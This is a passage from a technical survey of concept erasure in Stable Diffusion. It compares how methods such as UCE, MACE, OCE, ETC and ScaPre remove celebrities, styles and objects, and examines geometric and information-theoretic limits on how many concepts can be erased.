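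In a comparable test, *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek, 2026) removed directions from the embeddings of CLIP and similar models, then measured how often the correct ImageNet label was among the model's top five guesses. Removing 164 random directions out of 768 from CLIP ViT-L/14 lowered this accuracy only from 91.2% to 89.3%. For the largest model tested, SigLIP2 ViT-L/16, removing 405 of 1,024 lowered it from 89.0% to 83.9%. Classifying images is easier than generating them, and a classifier can still pick the right label after every embedding has lost some of its length. Even so, if each erasure removes only one or two directions, a shortage of directions is unlikely to explain a collapse after a few dozen erasures.

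### How many dimensions do concepts use?

There are two main ways to count dimensions. The linear count is the number of perpendicular directions that hold most of the variance, usually found by principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. The intrinsic count is how many numbers it takes to specify a point. A sheet of paper has two intrinsic dimensions even when crumpled up in three-dimensional space. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, estimate the intrinsic count from the distances between points, using the fact that in m dimensions, doubling a small distance multiplies the number of neighbours within it by about 2^m.

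The two counts can differ greatly. Gong and colleagues found 12 intrinsic dimensions in FaceNet's 128-dimensional face embeddings, 16 in SphereFace's 512-dimensional ones, and 19 in ResNet-34's 512-dimensional image features. Ji, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Colliding Biometric Identities for Digital Entities*, applied the linear count to another face recogniser with 512 dimensions. They averaged the embeddings for each of 360,232 people and found that 93 directions hold half of the variance and 269 hold 95%.

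Covering depends on how many concepts lie near a target, so the intrinsic count applies. On a sphere with 16 intrinsic dimensions, the simple bound for 60° caps is only 20. The number of directions available for edits depends on the linear count, because an edit to cross-attention changes a matrix. If the faces lie on a curved sheet that bends through hundreds of directions, a matrix edit can still treat distant parts of the sheet separately. Faces may therefore be crowded together even though plenty of directions remain for edits.

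The low intrinsic dimension counts may also leave out useful information. When Gong and colleagues trained a network to compress SphereFace's representations to 16 dimensions, the share of matching faces recognised on a hard test fell from 71.3% to 59.8%. Compressing ResNet-34's representations to 19 dimensions lowered accuracy on 100 kinds of object from 83.4% to 77.0%. Either the compression was imperfect or the dimensions it removed carry finer distinctions.

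For CLIP, the linear count is also high. Grzywaczewski and colleagues removed the 164 directions in ViT-L/14 along which captions and images vary least, and accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 91.1%. The remaining 604 directions may be useful. *DEFTS* removed even more directions.

*DEFTS* (2026), which adapts CLIP to new classes from a few examples, gradually removed directions from the text space, starting with those that vary least. In the setting with the highest accuracy, classification accuracy was 83.8% with the full space, 83.9% with 90% of the variance, 80.4% with 70% and 72.7% with 50%. Accuracy fell faster as more variance was removed, but there was no sudden drop. These results don't show how accuracy depends on the number of directions removed, because the same share of variance can come from many weak directions or a few strong ones.

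Text embeddings from models other than CLIP also have low intrinsic dimension. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found an intrinsic dimension far below the nominal one in every model it tested. Embeddings near a single text span even fewer dimensions. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) used language models to generate variations of medical texts and measured how many dimensions the variations' embeddings needed. With Llama-3.2-1B, they needed between 4 and 32 of the 768 dimensions, depending on how freely the model varied the text.

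None of these figures can be plugged directly into the formulas for Stable Diffusion. Grzywaczewski and colleagues measured one vector per caption, but Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers receive one vector per token (a word or part of a word). The 60° radius is also an assumption, and the minimum number of caps depends as heavily on the radius as on the dimension.

### When targets are not random

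The formulas also assume that concepts point in random directions. Grzywaczewski and colleagues mention the cone effect, in which a model's embeddings bunch together in a narrow part of the space. Because these embeddings share a common direction, flattening even one target's direction removes some of what the others share.

A small model shows what this does to the loss. Suppose every pair of concepts has the same cosine c. If a developer flattens the directions of N targets, a retained concept loses a fraction

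c²N / (1 − c + cN)

of its squared length. With c = 0.5, the first target costs 25%, two together cost 33%, ten cost 45%, and no number of further targets takes the loss above 50%. The shared direction is mostly gone after the first few erasures, and later ones have little left to damage. Bunching therefore makes the first erasures expensive and the later ones cheap, which is again saturation. An edit that protects a retain set can largely avoid this cost, since it has to leave alone the direction that the retained concepts share.

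Concepts also cluster by subject. *LiteEmbed* (2026) analysed CLIP's text space and found that the direction of greatest variance separates broad categories, such as a British Shorthair cat from an SUV. Finer distinctions, such as between the cat breeds Maine Coon and Bengal, appear along the direction with the fourth-greatest variance. Trimming weak directions therefore risks blurring closely related concepts before broad categories.

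Because concepts cluster, a single share p cannot describe the damage. Suppose that erasing one celebrity ruins 5% of the other celebrities but only 0.05% of unrelated concepts. By the covering formula, 20 erasures ruin 64% of the remaining celebrities and 1% of everything else, and 100 erasures ruin 99% and 5%. Both shares approach 100% as erasures accumulate, but the in-domain share rises much faster. A model could therefore lose nearly all its in-domain concepts while its cross-domain score hardly changed.

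The shape of the damaged region matters less than these departures from randomness. A closed-form edit also disturbs a second cap, opposite β on the sphere, because βᵀc can be negative, but this at most doubles the covered area.

### How many faces can a model keep apart?

Face recognition has packing calculations based on measured data. A recogniser turns each photograph into a point on a sphere and accepts two photographs as the same person if the cosine between their points exceeds a threshold. The false acceptance rate is the share of pairs of different people that it wrongly accepts. The capacity is the number of people it can tell apart.

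Boddeti, Sreekumar and Ross (2023) apply this to image generators in *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models*. They generate tens of thousands of faces, run a recogniser on them, and treat the whole population as one large cap on a 512-dimensional sphere and each identity as a smaller cap. They widen both caps by an angle that depends on the recogniser's threshold and take the ratio of their areas as the capacity. For StyleGAN3, this gives at most 1.43 million identities at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, about 18,000 at 1% and 562 at 10%. For the diffusion model DCFace, which can draw the same invented person repeatedly, it gives about 11,900 at 0.1%.

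DCFace's figure is lower largely because its pictures of one person lie farther apart. Boddeti and colleagues could measure this spread directly for DCFace, but for StyleGAN3 they had to use a value from photographs of real people. A small difference in the assumed spread can therefore change the capacity a hundredfold.

In *On the Capacity of Face Representation*, Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2017) had earlier estimated how many people a face recogniser itself can tell apart. They unfolded the embeddings into a lower-dimensional space and divided the volume of the whole population's ellipsoid by the volume of one person's. At a false acceptance rate of 1%, the upper limit is 27,000 people for FaceNet and 84,000 for SphereFace. For FaceNet, it falls to 2,200 at a rate of 0.1% and to 16 at 0.001%.

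Here capacity falls as the permitted error rate falls, because a stricter limit on errors requires a wider margin around each person. In the later method of Boddeti and colleagues, capacity falls as the error rate rises, because a higher rate means a looser threshold. The recogniser then accepts faces from a wider angle, so each identity takes up more room. This later convention is closer to the caps that erasure damages.

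The calculation by Ji and colleagues is the closest to the covering formula above. They wanted to give artificial agents faces that no recogniser would match to a real person. They modelled real faces as a sphere with 269 dimensions and calculated that a cap reaching to cosine 0.391, or 67°, covers 1.35 × 10⁻¹¹ of the surface. At least 74 billion identities should then fit. The guaranteed number falls to 24 million at 71° and rises to 200 trillion at 63°, a more than eight-million-fold difference over eight degrees. They also placed 10 million artificial identities, as points in the embedding space, among the 360,232 real ones without any collisions, and turned 1 million of these points into pictures.

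Fewer people fit in the space when each is represented by real images rather than a single point, because one person's images map to many different points. Razeghi shows that if every image of a person lies within an angle ρ of that person's centre, people can be told apart if their centres are 2ρ further apart than the recogniser's threshold alone requires. He then tested 200 computer-generated people, each in up to 24 pictures. The best of three recognisers reliably matched pictures of the same person for only 70 of them, and at most 58 of those 70 could be told apart from one another.

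When Razeghi projected this recogniser's embeddings from 512 dimensions down to 256, 128, 64 and 32, the number of people it could reliably recognise and tell apart fell from 58 to 30, 12, 1 and 0. The decline came mostly from pictures of the same person no longer matching, and little of it came from different people crowding together. At 128 dimensions, only 12 people still had pictures that reliably matched one another, and all 12 could be told apart.

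Most of these estimates leave room for more celebrity erasures than anyone is likely to request, but the lowest two, 562 and 16, do not. The estimates measure whether a recogniser can distinguish faces. Erasure is more demanding, because editing the embedding of one celebrity's name may still affect another celebrity who looks quite different in pictures.

### What must be lost when concepts are correlated

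Some losses are unavoidable however many dimensions the space has. If a retained concept helps to predict the erased one, a model cannot keep all information about the retained concept while losing all information about the erased one. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates the minimum loss. Let X be the original representation, A the concept to remove and Z the edited representation, computed from X alone. H(X) is the entropy of X, its average information content in bits, and I(Z; A) is the information that Z carries about A. Erasure is perfect when I(Z; A) = 0.

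Since Z depends on A only through X, the information in Z can be split as

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A).

Perfect erasure makes the first term zero, and the second cannot exceed H(X | A), the entropy that X still has once A is known. The edited representation therefore keeps at most H(X | A) bits, and the unavoidable loss is

H(X) − H(X | A) = I(X; A).

In the simplest example, four representations are equally likely, and each of the two values of A has a group of two. X carries two bits, and the best eraser keeps one bit by pairing each representation in the first group with one in the second and giving both the same output. The theorem assumes that the set of representations is finite and that no representation belongs to more than one group. The paper's method reaches the limit when every group has the same set of probabilities, in any order. If these sets differ between groups, perfect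 erasure is still possible, but the method loses more information than the minimum.

The same argument applies to any single retained concept K. After perfect erasure of A, the representation can hold at most H(K | A) bits about K, so it must lose at least I(K; A) bits. Suppose A and K are yes-or-no concepts, each present half the time, that agree in 90% of cases. K carries one bit, and erasing A removes at least 0.53 bits of that. If A and K always agree, erasing A removes the whole bit.

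In the theorem, A can be a list of targets. Each new target A_k raises the minimum loss by the information it carries about X beyond what the earlier targets carry, I(X; A_k | A₁, …, A_(k−1)). If X determines every target, the total is H(A₁, …, A_N), which never exceeds the sum of the individual entropies. This total grows proportionally as independent targets are added, but levels off when targets overlap. Rare concepts add little to it, since a concept that appears in a thousandth of all images carries only 0.011 bits. The minimum loss from erasing a thousand such concepts is therefore at most about 11 bits.

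For a single retained concept, however, the loss from erasing several targets can exceed the sum of the losses from erasing each one alone. Suppose a picture shows a wedding exactly when it contains both a bride and a groom, and each appears independently in half of the pictures. "Wedding" then carries 0.81 bits of information. Perfectly erasing either "bride" or "groom" alone removes at least 0.31 bits, while perfectly erasing both removes all 0.81, which is more than the two minimum losses combined (0.62 bits). Information theory therefore allows the loss to accelerate for abilities that depend on combinations of targets, even though the total loss across everything the model represents cannot accelerate in this way.

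The limit is weaker in practice for two reasons. First, it depends on correlations in the data, which need not reflect how the model stores concepts. Guerner and colleagues give a toy language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The verb then reveals the grammatical number, so removing every trace of number means removing the verb as well. They avoid this by measuring information as if verb and number varied independently, which lets them remove number and keep the verb. Second, most developers don't need perfect erasure. Redirecting Van Gogh to "painting" stops the model from producing the style but need not remove every statistical hint of it.

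Existing methods also fall short of the theoretical limit. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* tested several on artificial data where the bound could be calculated. Two linear methods, INLP and LEACE, kept most of the original information but left much of the concept recoverable. Two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, removed the concept but mapped the representations into a small region and lost far more information than necessary. The paper's own method removed the concept completely and, when the groups had equal distributions, kept as much information as the bound allows. Each comparison used the same concept and data, so the extra loss came from the method.

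## Erasing many concepts at once, from twenty to two thousand

In 2023, most erasure methods could handle only a few concepts at a time. By 2026, researchers had erased 2,072 concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.4 in a single operation, and the model's scores on everyday prompts barely changed. Other methods ruined the same model when they erased 50 concepts, and one did so with 10. These differences are a problem for the geometric explanation, which predicts that all methods that erase the same concepts equally well will reach the same limit.

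### Twenty targets with separate adapters

In 2024, Lyu, Yang and colleagues, in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, introduced SPM, which leaves the model's own weights alone. It attaches a tiny trainable adapter for each target, so that a layer that used to compute Wx now computes

y = Wx + γ · (v_regᵀx) · v_sig.

The adapter pushes the output in the direction v_sig, and v_reg determines how strongly it responds to the input x. If γ is fixed at 1, the adapter makes the same kind of change as the closed-form edit αβᵀ for a single target, except that training finds the two vectors. With several targets, the adapters' contributions add up.

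SPM limits interference in two ways. During training, it samples other text embeddings, favouring those far from the target, and penalises the adapter for changing the model's predictions on them. During generation, it sets γ to the larger of the similarity between the prompt and the target's name and the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt. The Van Gogh adapter therefore works at full strength when a prompt names him and only weakly on most other prompts.

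Lyu and colleagues report measurements for erasing one to three cartoon characters and show sample pictures for up to 20 targets. To measure side effects, they compared the edited models' pictures of an unrelated concept, "legislator", with the unedited model's. As the number of targets rose from one to three, the FID with their method, SPM, rose from 7 to 16 to 21. With Selective Amnesia, an earlier method that retrains the model on generated images, it rose from 47 to 152 to 185, so the damage was already severe with two targets.

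SPM also erased concepts less thoroughly than some other methods. After three erasures, CLIP matched 26% of SPM's "Snoopy" images to the replacement concept rather than to Snoopy, compared with 60% for ESD. When other researchers later used SPM to erase 50 kinds of object, the model could still generate most of them.

### One hundred celebrities

Also in 2024, *MACE*, by Lu, Wang and colleagues, erased 100 celebrities. The text encoder mixes information between the words of a prompt, so Stable Diffusion can draw a puppy even if the vector for "puppy" is replaced with the vector for the end-of-prompt marker. MACE therefore begins with a closed-form edit that changes the keys and values of the surrounding words. In a prompt about an airplane, for example, those words now produce the keys and values they would have in the same prompt about the sky.

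MACE then trains a separate LoRA module for each celebrity. Each module is a pair of thin matrices whose product MACE adds to W_K or W_V. Training reduces the attention from the part of the image showing the celebrity to the celebrity's name. It focuses on the later denoising steps because, in the earlier ones, the image could still become any of several people, and changing those steps for Bill Clinton could also damage images of Bill Murray.

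Finally, MACE merges the 100 modules by solving a least-squares problem for one matrix that handles each celebrity's name as that celebrity's module would, and ordinary text as the original matrix did. Lu and colleagues tested what each part of MACE contributes, using the same 100 targets and 100 retained celebrities in every test. The table gives the percentage of images in which a face recogniser identified the right person.

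| Version of MACE | Target accuracy | Retention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-form edit only | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| Modules merged by weighted sum | 0.1 | 32.2 |
| Modules merged by least squares | 18.7 | 61.8 |
| Least squares, with training on later steps | 4.3 | 84.6 |

Better merging nearly doubled retention but erased the targets less thoroughly. Training on later steps raised retention by 23 points and also made the targets harder to recognise. Erasing these 100 people therefore did not require the damage that this change avoided.

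Lu and colleagues also tested the older methods on erasing 1, 5, 10 and 100 celebrities. UCE's ability to preserve other celebrities fell rapidly when it erased more than 10, and its scores on COCO prompts fell outside the range Lu and colleagues considered reasonable. ESD removed the celebrities but often produced pictures without a face. FMN fine-tunes the model to pay less attention to the target's name. Both FMN and the method of Kumari and colleagues preserved other celebrities mainly because they failed to erase the targets.

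MACE declined too between 10 and 100 targets. Lu and colleagues warned that this could become a limit when erasing thousands.

Models can also collapse well before 100 targets. In *DYME*, Liu, Zhang and Yuan (2025) used six existing methods to erase between 5 and 20 object classes. At 20 targets, ESD, FMN and the method of Kumari and colleagues scored only about 30% on a combined measure of erasure and retention. Models edited with FMN still drew the targets, while those edited with the other two methods increasingly produced meaningless images.

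DYME, their own method, trains an adapter for each target but switches on only those the current prompt requires. With one target per prompt, it scored about 91%, and adding more adapters to the collection made essentially no difference because the unused ones stay off. A prompt with no target activates no adapter, so DYME's retention scores are identical to the unedited model's. These results don't show that a model can withstand many accumulated edits, because DYME avoids accumulating them. It also needs a way to decide which adapters each prompt requires.

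When a prompt contains several targets, the adapters can interfere with each other. With two targets in a prompt, at least one was still visible in 40% of images. This fell to 2% after Liu and colleagues trained the adapters to push the output in perpendicular directions.

### Fifty celebrities, eight methods

Two papers compare methods for erasing 50 celebrities: *Erasing Thousands of Concepts* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which introduces ETC, and *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces OCE. ESD-x is the version of ESD that changes only the cross-attention layers, and CPE is the nonlinear method Concept Pinpoint Eraser. The table leaves out the FID scores of Sun and colleagues because they use a different reference set, the unedited model's images.

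| Method | Target accuracy (Seo) | Retention accuracy (Seo) | COCO FID (Seo) | Target accuracy (Sun) | Retention accuracy (Sun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 91.4 | 90.9 | 14.0 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| FMN | 60.0 | 56.0 | 12.5 | 35.8 | 56.1 |
| ESD-x | 7.3 | 10.4 | 14.4 | – | – |
| UCE | 0.1 | 1.4 | 97.1 | 38.9 | 88.3 |
| *SPEED* | 3.8 | 73.8 | 14.0 | 4.0 | 95.1 |
| MACE | 3.3 | 84.6 | 12.4 | 3.8 | 93.2 |
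| CPE | 0.4 | 88.3 | 14.1 | – | – |
| ETC | 0.2 | 89.4 | 13.6 | – | – |
| OCE | – | – | – | 2.7 | 95.9 |

In the tests by Seo and colleagues, UCE, CPE and ETC all erased the fifty target celebrities almost completely. Retention was 1.4% with UCE and about 89% with the other two, compared with 91% for the unedited model. Erasing fifty celebrities therefore need not reduce retention much, and UCE's collapse must come from how it edits the model.

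ESD-x failed differently. It lost nearly all the retained celebrities, an in-domain collapse, but its COCO FID barely moved.

In one group's test, UCE destroyed everything, while in the other's it preserved most of the celebrities it was meant to keep but left more than a third of the targets unerased. The difference probably comes from the weight on the retain term in UCE's formula, which researchers choose for each experiment. Too little weight lets the edit spread to other concepts, and too much keeps it from erasing the targets.

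UCE's breaking point also varies across the wider literature. It broke down somewhere beyond 10 celebrities in tests by Lu and colleagues, and between 100 and 500 artists in tests by Gandikota and colleagues. A figure for when UCE collapses therefore means little without the settings and the type of concept.

### Rotating the weights

OCE rotates the weights instead of adding the usual change Δ to them. Sun and colleagues argue that a concept's meaning depends mainly on the directions of the vectors in a weight matrix, and that image quality depends on the angles between them. The model still drew a cat when they halved the weights, but image quality collapsed when they rotated each vector separately. Rotating the whole layer together changes the vectors' directions but preserves their lengths and the angles between them.

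For one target, OCE looks for the orthogonal matrix P (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) that minimises

‖PWC₁ − WC*‖² + ‖PWC₀ − WC₀‖².

As in the ordinary closed-form edit, C₁ holds the target embeddings, C* the anchors and C₀ the retain set. The solution comes from the matrix

M = W(C*C₁ᵀ + C₀C₀ᵀ)Wᵀ.

A singular value decomposition writes M as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal, and the best P is UVᵀ. For many targets, OCE only pushes them as a group towards the subspace that the anchors span, instead of moving each one onto its own anchor. With 100 celebrities, this change lowered target accuracy from 7.6% to 3.4% and raised retention from 91.4% to 94.4%.

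Sun and colleagues also ran the competing methods with 10, 50 and 100 celebrities. The table gives retention accuracy, which was 97.5% before any edit.

| Method | 10 targets | 50 targets | 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumari and colleagues | 87.3 | 32.3 | 11.1 |
| RECE | 80.0 | 36.2 | 21.8 |
| UCE | 90.9 | 88.3 | 76.8 |
| MACE | 96.7 | 93.2 | 91.6 |
| *SPEED* | 96.5 | 95.1 | 92.7 |
| OCE | 96.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 |

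RECE, which repeats a UCE-style edit for embeddings that still bring back the target, did the most damage outside the domain. Its CLIP score on COCO prompts fell from 26.6 to 19.7 with 10 targets and to 13.8 with 50. The method of Kumari and colleagues still scored 25.6 with 100 targets, although the model had lost the ability to generate almost all the other celebrities.

OCE lost 0.6 points of retention with 10 targets, 1.6 with 50 and 3.1 with 100. Between 50 and 100 targets, the loss grew roughly in proportion to their number. Each figure comes from 500 images, so differences of about a point could be chance, but a sudden collapse would have been obvious.

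### Fifty kinds of object

Erasing objects is a different test because classes such as "sports car" and "convertible" overlap. In *Forget Many, Forget Right*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) erased 50 ImageNet classes at once. The table includes their method (ScaPre) and Sculpting Memory, which fine-tunes selected weights.

| Method | Target accuracy | COCO CLIP score | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|
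| Unedited | 87.7 | 31.4 | 13.9 |
| MACE | 78.9 | 31.2 | 17.7 |
| SPM | 76.5 | 30.5 | 15.3 |
| Sculpting Memory | 22.5 | 28.8 | 14.9 |
| ESD | 19.6 | 28.2 | 18.1 |
| ScaPre | 3.9 | 29.4 | 17.2 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 22.2 | 56.8 |
| RECE | 0.0 | 21.8 | 62.6 |

UCE and RECE reached zero target accuracy by wrecking the model. MACE, which removed 100 celebrities, left most of the objects in place.

ScaPre is a closed-form method. It penalises directions that many targets share, since edits are most likely to conflict there, and it concentrates the change on output channels whose activity distinguishes target prompts from neutral ones. It then moves the new matrix partway back towards the original's pattern of correlations. Before that last step, the new matrix W solves

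BW + WA = V*C_Eᵀ,

where A contains the penalties on input directions, B the channel weights, C_E the target embeddings and V* the outputs that should replace the targets' own. Deng and colleagues say that V* is often zero for complete forgetting. Under their assumptions, however, the only solution is then W = 0, a matrix that ignores the prompt altogether. The version that produced their results presumably differs from the published equation, so it is hard to say which part of the design deserves the credit.

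The ScaPre paper claims that its method can erase up to five times as many concepts as the best competing method while keeping quality acceptable. That factor depends on the threshold for acceptable quality. At 50 targets, Sculpting Memory had a better FID than ScaPre and a CLIP score only 0.6 lower. Its clearer weakness was incomplete erasure. Its accuracy on the target concepts, which should be low after erasure, was nearly six times ScaPre's.

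ScaPre's retention accuracy fell considerably, from 85.4% with 5 targets to 83.2% with 10, 76.3% with 25 and 72.1% with 50. The decline slowed from about 0.45 points per additional target between 5 and 25 targets to about 0.17 points between 25 and 50.

A harder test used five groups of similar classes, such as dog breeds and types of boat. In each group, Deng and colleagues erased two classes and tried to keep the other three. ScaPre reduced accuracy on the erased classes from 83.9% to 5.8%, and on the kept classes from 86.6% to 76.3%. Every other method either removed the whole group or left it mostly intact, with the two accuracies within three points of each other. UCE, for example, scored 2.9% on the erased classes and 5.6% on the kept ones.

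### Why a linear edit runs out of room

UCE, MACE and OCE all produce a changed matrix, so their edits are linear. Concept Pinpoint Eraser (CPE, 2025) uses nonlinear modules instead. According to Seo and colleagues, the CPE paper identifies theoretical limits of linear modules and shows that nonlinear ones preserve other concepts better when many concepts are erased.

A simple case shows the problem. Suppose a retained actor's embedding is halfway between those of two targets, r = ½c₁ + ½c₂. Any linear edit must then satisfy

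Δr = ½Δc₁ + ½Δc₂.

The actor's output shifts by the average of the two targets' shifts, regardless of how the developer computed Δ. It stays unchanged only if those two shifts cancel out. More generally, the targets' shifts determine the shift of every embedding that is a linear combination of the targets. Stable Diffusion v1.4's embeddings have 768 dimensions, so once the targets include 768 linearly independent embeddings, their shifts determine the shift for every possible prompt.

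A nonlinear module can avoid this by responding only when the overlap with the edit's direction exceeds a threshold. Suppose the overlap is 1 for a target and 0.5 for a neighbour. A linear edit moves the neighbour half as far as the target, while a module with a threshold of 0.7 does not move the neighbour at all.

The linear limit cannot explain the collapses at 10 to 100 targets, because OCE is linear and lost only three points with 100 celebrities. Seo and colleagues compared a linear module with a nonlinear one of about the same size on 50 celebrities. The linear module had 7.9% target accuracy and 88.1% retention, and the nonlinear one had 0.2% and 89.4%. Linearity made erasure less complete but hardly affected other celebrities. But with thousands of targets, there are more constraints than dimensions, so a linear edit cannot satisfy them all exactly.

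### How ETC erases 2,072 concepts

ETC (Erasing Thousands of Concepts), the method of Seo and colleagues, treats each concept as a cloud of embeddings, because the vector for a name changes with the sentence around it. They inserted each name into 2,582 sentences written by ChatGPT and recorded the vector of the name's last token. They compressed each cloud to 32 dimensions and described it with the mixture

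P_c(z) = Σᵢ πᵢ · t(z | μᵢ, Σᵢ, νᵢ).

Here t is a Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. There are four components, and component i has weight πᵢ, centre μᵢ, spread Σᵢ and tail parameter νᵢ. ETC erases the central part of the cloud. It uses points from the outer edge as examples of what to leave alone, so it needs no hand-picked retain set.

Next, ETC chooses an anchor for each target. It combines the clouds of three similar concepts and finds the map

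T(z) = AVz + b

that brings the target's cloud as close as possible to the combined one. V converts between the two compressed spaces, while A and b are fitted. In the example given for Chris Evans, the three are Tom Cruise, Leonardo DiCaprio and Chris Hemsworth. Because such a simple map cannot match the combined cloud exactly, the result tends to fall between the three and produce an unfamiliar face. With 50 celebrities, these blended anchors gave 89.4% retention, compared with 86.5% for generic ones such as "a person", and erasure was about equally complete. The finding by Bui and colleagues that close anchors do less harm therefore seems to hold for many targets too.

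A neural network then learns to apply all of these maps. It is a mixture of experts, meaning a set of small subnetworks with a router that chooses which of them process each input. If f is a text embedding and E(f) is the network's correction, training minimises

‖W(f_tar + E(f_tar)) − Wf_map‖² + λ‖W(f_edge + E(f_edge)) − Wf_edge‖².

W is the matrix that passes text embeddings to the image network. The first term moves target embeddings f_tar to their replacements f_map, and the second keeps the edge points f_edge in place. In the largest test, the network had 75 million parameters, about 7.6% of the full model, and 12 of its 16 experts processed each input. Data preparation and training took around eight hours on one GPU, while CPE took 242 hours for the same targets.

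Anyone with access to the model could remove such a module, so Seo and colleagues add noise to W, concentrated in the directions that the targets use, and train the module to compensate. Without the module, the model no longer produces normal images. The text encoder and the rest of the image network keep their original weights.

### Results with 2,072 targets

The targets were 949 celebrities, 693 artistic styles and 430 fictional characters. Seo and colleagues tested retention on 325 other celebrities, 430 other styles and 279 other characters from the same lists. Each of 203 people compared 40 images from the edited model with images from the unedited one, for a total of 8,120 ratings. They judged whether the edited model's image still showed the concept and whether its quality had held up. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

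| Method | Erased celebrities still shown | Retained celebrities still shown | Retained celebrities, good quality | Retained styles still shown | Retained characters still shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 20.0 | 27.8 | 29.1 | 24.0 | 14.0 |
| *SPEED* | 21.6 | 21.7 | 60.2 | 19.4 | 12.7 |
| MACE | 39.6 | 46.8 | 70.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 |
| CPE | 16.4 | 54.4 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 43.0 |
| ETC | 9.9 | 68.8 | 93.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
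| SAFREE | 87.9 | 90.1 | 87.9 | 86.6 | 84.3 |

The linear methods affected targets and retained concepts almost equally. With *SPEED*, people recognised 21.6% of the erased celebrities and 21.7% of the retained ones. The two nonlinear methods, ETC and CPE, were much better at both erasing targets and preserving retained concepts. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nonlinearity, because the methods also differ in their anchors, their training and what they are designed to preserve, and nobody ran a linear version of ETC on the full list.

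SAFREE, which adjusts generation without changing any weights, erased almost nothing, so its scores give a rough idea of how often people would recognise these concepts in an undamaged model. Seo and colleagues write that ETC matches or exceeds SAFREE on retained concepts, but in their human ratings ETC scored 21 points lower on celebrities, 15 lower on styles and 12 lower on characters. If the ratings were spread evenly, each figure in the table comes from about 226 of them, with a margin of error of around six points, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

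An automated judge, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, rated ETC more favourably than the human raters did. It recognised 96% of the retained celebrities with ETC and 89% with SAFREE, but still scored SAFREE higher on styles. The human ratings seem the better guide to celebrities' likenesses, and they indicate that erasure did some harm to the celebrities meant to be kept.

ETC showed no comparable loss on everyday prompts. On 30,000 COCO captions, it had an FID of 13.96 and a CLIP score of 31.28, compared with 14.04 and 31.34 for the unedited model. CPE scored 16.4 and 30.6. MACE scored 88.3 and 18.2, which supports the warning by Lu and colleagues about thousands of targets.

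### Is there a low geometric ceiling?

ETC erased more than two-fifths of the celebrities on the list, and people still recognised over two-thirds of the retained ones they were shown. Weak erasure doesn't explain this high retention, because ETC also erased celebrities more completely than any other method in the test. Concepts are therefore not so crowded that erasing a few dozen or a few hundred must ruin the rest.

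If SAFREE's 90.1% represents an undamaged model, people recognised the retained celebrities 24% less often after ETC's erasures. Even if the 949 celebrity erasures caused all of that loss, the covering formula implies that each ruined only about 0.03% of other celebrities. The same calculation for UCE, which collapsed when erasing 50 celebrities, gives about 8% per erasure. The ETC figure comes from human judges and the UCE figure from a face recogniser, but that can hardly account for a difference of nearly 300 times. The size of the damaged region therefore depends heavily on the erasure method.

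Within a single method, erasing a larger region around each name can still harm its neighbours, with almost no benefit. When Seo and colleagues erased 50 celebrities, they varied how much of each target's cloud counted as the target. Widening that region from 90% to 99.9% lowered retention from 89.4% to 82.5%, while target accuracy fell only from 0.24% to 0.16%.

It is unclear whether ETC's remaining losses come from overlapping concepts or from imperfect training. It is also unclear how those losses change as the number of targets rises from 50 to 2,072, because no curve covers that range on the same model and measure. The nearest comparison is a test with 515 targets on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, where people recognised 72.9% of the retained celebrities with ETC and 96.0% with SAFREE. That gap is about as large as the one with 2,072 targets, but the model and the mix of targets were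 different.

ETC's module sits in front of a largely intact image model and intercepts the names the module has learned to recognise. Its success therefore shows that the text embeddings of thousands of names are distinct enough for a nonlinear network to separate them from other names, but not that the image model's cross-attention matrices could absorb thousands of edits.

Erased material can also come back, because most of the original weights remain. In a separate test, an attack that searches for prompts to revive erased content succeeded in 53% of attempts against ETC and 30% against CPE, which includes training against such attacks. Adding that training to ETC lowered the attack's success rate to 29%.

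Finally, Seo and colleagues trained the module once, with all the targets known in advance, so their test does not show whether damage builds up from one edit to the next.

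## Erasing twelve styles or objects one after another

Suppose a developer has erased 50 celebrities from a model and is then asked to erase one more. The developer can erase all 51 together from the original model, or erase only the new one from the edited model, which takes much less computation. Lee and colleagues compared the two procedures on the same targets. After twelve edits in a row, the model could no longer generate meaningful images, while erasing the same targets together preserved much more of its ability.

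### Same targets, two procedures

The model tested was a version of Stable Diffusion from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for erasure methods. The model can draw 20 kinds of object in 60 artistic styles, and it comes with classifiers that recognise both. Before any erasure, the classifiers detect the right concept in over 98% of the model's pictures. Every prompt combines an object with a style, as in "A bear image in Byzantine style".

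Lee and colleagues made one random sequence of 12 styles and another of 12 objects. After each erasure, they tested in-domain and cross-domain retention on 12 styles and 8 objects that were in neither sequence. The object sequence is more drastic because it erases more than half of the benchmark's objects.

Their main erasure method was Concept Ablation, the fine-tuning method of Kumari and colleagues. They also tested EraseDiff and Sculpting Memory.

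Both procedures worked well for the first request. In the sequential runs, the targets stayed erased as more requests came in, but retention fell steeply both in-domain and cross-domain. Lee and colleagues report that the simultaneous runs retained far more, especially outside the target's domain. EraseDiff also lost both kinds of retention over the sequence. In *Continuous Concepts Removal in Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2025) likewise found that existing methods work poorly when concepts have to be removed one after another.

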